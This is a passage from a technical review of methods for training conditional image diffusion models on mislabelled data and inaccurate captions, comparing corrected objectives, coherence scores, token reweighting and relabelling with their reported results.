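|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary training only) | 1.92 | 10.23 | 77.7% |
| 20% | 2.00 → 2.06 | 16.21 → 12.16 | 66.8% → 70.9% |
| 40% | 2.07 → 2.43 | 30.45 → 15.92 | 47.2% → 62.3% |
| 60% | 2.17 → 2.55 | 48.94 → 23.36 | 29.7% → 52.4% |
| 80% | 2.22 → 2.44 | 72.51 → 53.57 | 9.9% → 24.7% |

With ordinary training, FID barely changed even when 80 percent of the labels were wrong, while class-wise FID became seven times as high. The generators still produced good pictures, but of the wrong classes, as the mixture formula predicts. The corrected objective reversed much of the increase in class-wise FID but made overall FID slightly worse. At 80 percent errors, a classifier trained on the corrected model's pictures beat chance and one trained on the ordinary model's pictures did not, so the labels still contained information that training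 could use.

The method also worked on systematic errors. Na and colleagues gave 40 percent of the pictures in certain classes the label of a similar class, such as "dog" for cats, and the method improved class-wise FID from 15.18 to 12.54. Stronger guidance would also favour the right class here, since most pictures labelled "dog" by this procedure are dogs.

Another variant used the fixed proportions from the table instead of the changing weights. In theory, this can't produce the correct predictions. Yet with 40 percent random errors, its class-wise FID was 16.26, almost as good as the full method's 15.92, and its classifier accuracy was slightly better. Its overall FID was worse, at 3.20 against 2.43. One explanation is that the fixed weights are nearly right at high noise, where the network determines the class, and wrong at low noise, where it fills in the details. That would support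 the earlier argument that false labels do harm mainly at high noise.

The results were weaker on harder data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, random errors in 40 percent of the labels cut classifier accuracy from 39.5 to 15.4 percent, and the corrected objective raised it only to 21.2 percent. On clothing photographs from websites, where about 62 percent of labels were correct, FID improved from 6.67 to 4.94, but classifier accuracy rose only from 46.5 to 47.8 percent.

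Captions are even harder, because nobody can list every caption that might have been true of a picture. A developer could perhaps apply the idea to one doubtful word at a time. If the word were "dog", they would run the generator on the caption with and without it, then weight the two outputs by the probability that the picture contains a dog. That probability would have to come from something that recognises dogs more reliably than the captioner does.

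### Telling the model how well each caption fits

In *Don't drop your samples! Coherence-aware training benefits Conditional diffusion*, Dufour, Besnier and colleagues (2024) keep the false captions but give the network an additional input, so that it can rely less on captions that fit badly. This input is a coherence score $c$ for each training example, from 0 for a caption that fits its picture badly to 1 for one that fits well. The loss is otherwise the usual one. For text, they calculated a CLIP score for every pair, sorted the pairs into eight groups by that score, and used the group's position as the coherence score.

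In the terms of the mixture formula, the network can now learn a different error rate $h_c$ for each level of coherence:

$$p(x\mid y,c)=(1-h_c)\,p_{\text{true}}(x\mid y,c)+h_c\,p_{\text{false}}(x\mid y,c)$$

At sampling time the user sets $c=1$ and gets the mixture with the fewest errors. This mainly addresses weakened conditioning, since an ordinary network that can't distinguish good captions from bad ones may respond less to all of them. A network given $c$ can discount the poorly fitting captions and still rely on the others. Chen and colleagues added noise to every caption's embedding, which doesn't separate good captions from bad ones.

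The method also changes guidance. In place of a blank caption, it uses a prediction with a coherence of 0:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y,1)+\omega\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y,1)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y,0)\big]$$

where $\omega$ equals $s-1$ in the earlier notation. For the text experiments, the researchers used a random string of characters as the caption in the zero-coherence prediction.

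Dufour and colleagues compared four ways of handling captions that fit their pictures badly, training on web pictures and testing with MS-COCO captions. The figures below are for the smaller of their two model sizes, with each method at the guidance setting that gave it the best FID. They calculated FID from CLIP features, so the values aren't comparable with ordinary FID.

| Treatment of poorly fitting captions | FID (CLIP features) | CLIP score |
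|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 25.96 |
| Lower weight in the loss | 98.3 | 25.15 |
| Removal of the worst three groups | 85.8 | 26.52 |
| Coherence score as an input | 69.4 | 26.16 |

Removing badly captioned pictures helped a little, but keeping them and flagging their captions gave a much better FID, which suggests that a model can learn from a picture even when its caption is bad. Flagging improved the CLIP score only slightly, and removal scored higher. In a survey of 36 people, participants preferred the pictures from the coherence-aware model, which was trained with flagged captions, in 89 percent of comparisons for matching the prompt and 95 percent for quality. However, the survey used only ten pairs of pictures for each rival method, and people may judge a better-looking picture to be a better match.

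Lowering the coherence input also shows what the network learned from bad captions. In an experiment on ImageNet with artificially corrupted labels, lowering the coherence to 0 reduced accuracy to chance. The same starting noise then produced the same picture whatever the class, so the network was ignoring the label entirely. With text, images generated at low coherence kept some features of the prompt, perhaps because many poorly fitting captions are still partly true.

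A developer could use the same control to look for wrong associations. If the prompt "a dog" at low coherence produces leashes more often than a blank prompt does, then the training pictures that poorly match their "dog" captions must often show leashes.

This would work only if the score detected false mentions. A CLIP score rates the whole caption, and one wrong object in a long and otherwise accurate description may hardly lower it. CLIP was also trained on web captions, which often mention dogs and leashes together, so it may give a picture of an empty leash a high score for "a dog on a leash". The false mention would then come with a high coherence score, and the network would learn from it as if it were accurate. Dufour and colleagues name unreliable scores as the method's main limitation.

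### Reducing the influence of doubtful words

Yu and colleagues try to identify the false words within a caption. They run LLaVA on the caption without the picture and record how strongly the preceding text predicts each token. A word that is very predictable from the text may be there because of language habits, like the fork invented for the plate of broccoli. During training, the program lowers the weight of such words in the generator's cross-attention. (The formula in the 2024 preprint makes the weight slightly negative, which may be a misprint.)

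This repair is aimed at wrong association. If "dog" has almost no influence on a picture of a leash, the training step can't do much to connect the two. The preprint reports these results for Stable Diffusion 2.1, without and with the reweighting:

| Measure | Share-Captioner's captions | LLaVA's captions |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 53% → 55% | 44% → 56% |
| Position | 31% → 33% | 30% → 27% |
| Number | 21% → 20% | 21% → 12% |
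| Features | 61% → 64% | 60% → 66% |
| Average | 41.5% → 43.0% | 38.8% → 40.3% |
| FID | 27.13 → 24.63 | 27.25 → 31.50 |

Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but on LLaVA's captions the scores for number and position fell and FID got worse. Each average rose by 1.5 points over 800 prompts, which chance could easily produce. The rise in the colour score and the fall in the number score on LLaVA's captions are probably too large to be due to chance alone.

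The method also seems to affect far more words than are false. The best setting reweighted tokens scoring above the 30th percentile, which would be about 70 percent of them, whereas fewer than a fifth of the objects in these captions were false. Many of the most predictable tokens are presumably words like "of" and the ends of stock phrases. If the reweighting did help, it may have acted more as general regularisation than as a filter for false mentions.

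Another result suggests that the measurements are unreliable. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, reweighting affected only a tenth of the tokens, so the average should have stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Instead it was 34.5 percent, lower than the average for either set of captions without reweighting. According to the preprint, these threshold tests used LLaVA's captions, but the row for the best setting is identical to the main result for Share-Captioner's captions, so it's unclear which baseline applies.

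Predictability from text alone is also a poor sign of falsehood, because "dog" is just as predictable after "leash" when the picture does contain a dog. A drop in a word's probability when the model is given the picture should be a better sign. Yu and colleagues also calculated this difference, but its distribution for false words differed only subtly from that for the rest. A captioning model's confidence may contain too little information about which of its words are false.

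### Correcting labels before training

Na and colleagues also tested the most direct repair, correcting the labels before training the generator in the ordinary way. For CIFAR-10 with 40 percent random errors, they relabelled the pictures using VolMinNet, a method for training a classifier on unreliable labels. Ordinary training on the new labels gave a class-wise FID of 11.42 and a classifier accuracy of 73.3 percent. Their corrected objective did worse on the original labels, with 15.92 and 62.3 percent. Combining both repairs gave 10.88 and 73.4 percent, not far from the results with entirely correct labels.

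Systematic errors were harder to remove than random ones. On CIFAR-100, the researchers corrected the labels with another method, DISC. When 40 percent of the labels were wrong at random, relabelling improved class-wise FID from 100.04 to 67.52, almost matching the 66.97 achieved with correct labels. When the same share of pictures had the label of a similar class, relabelling improved it only from 89.13 to 78.93.

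A relabelling method finds errors by looking for exceptions to a pattern, so it has trouble with systematic errors, which form patterns themselves. A developer who used one captioning model to check another would face the same difficulty. Both models may have learned from similar pictures that a leash usually comes with a dog, and the checker would then fail to flag captions that mention a dog when the picture shows only a leash. Such false mentions are the most likely to teach the image generator a wrong association.
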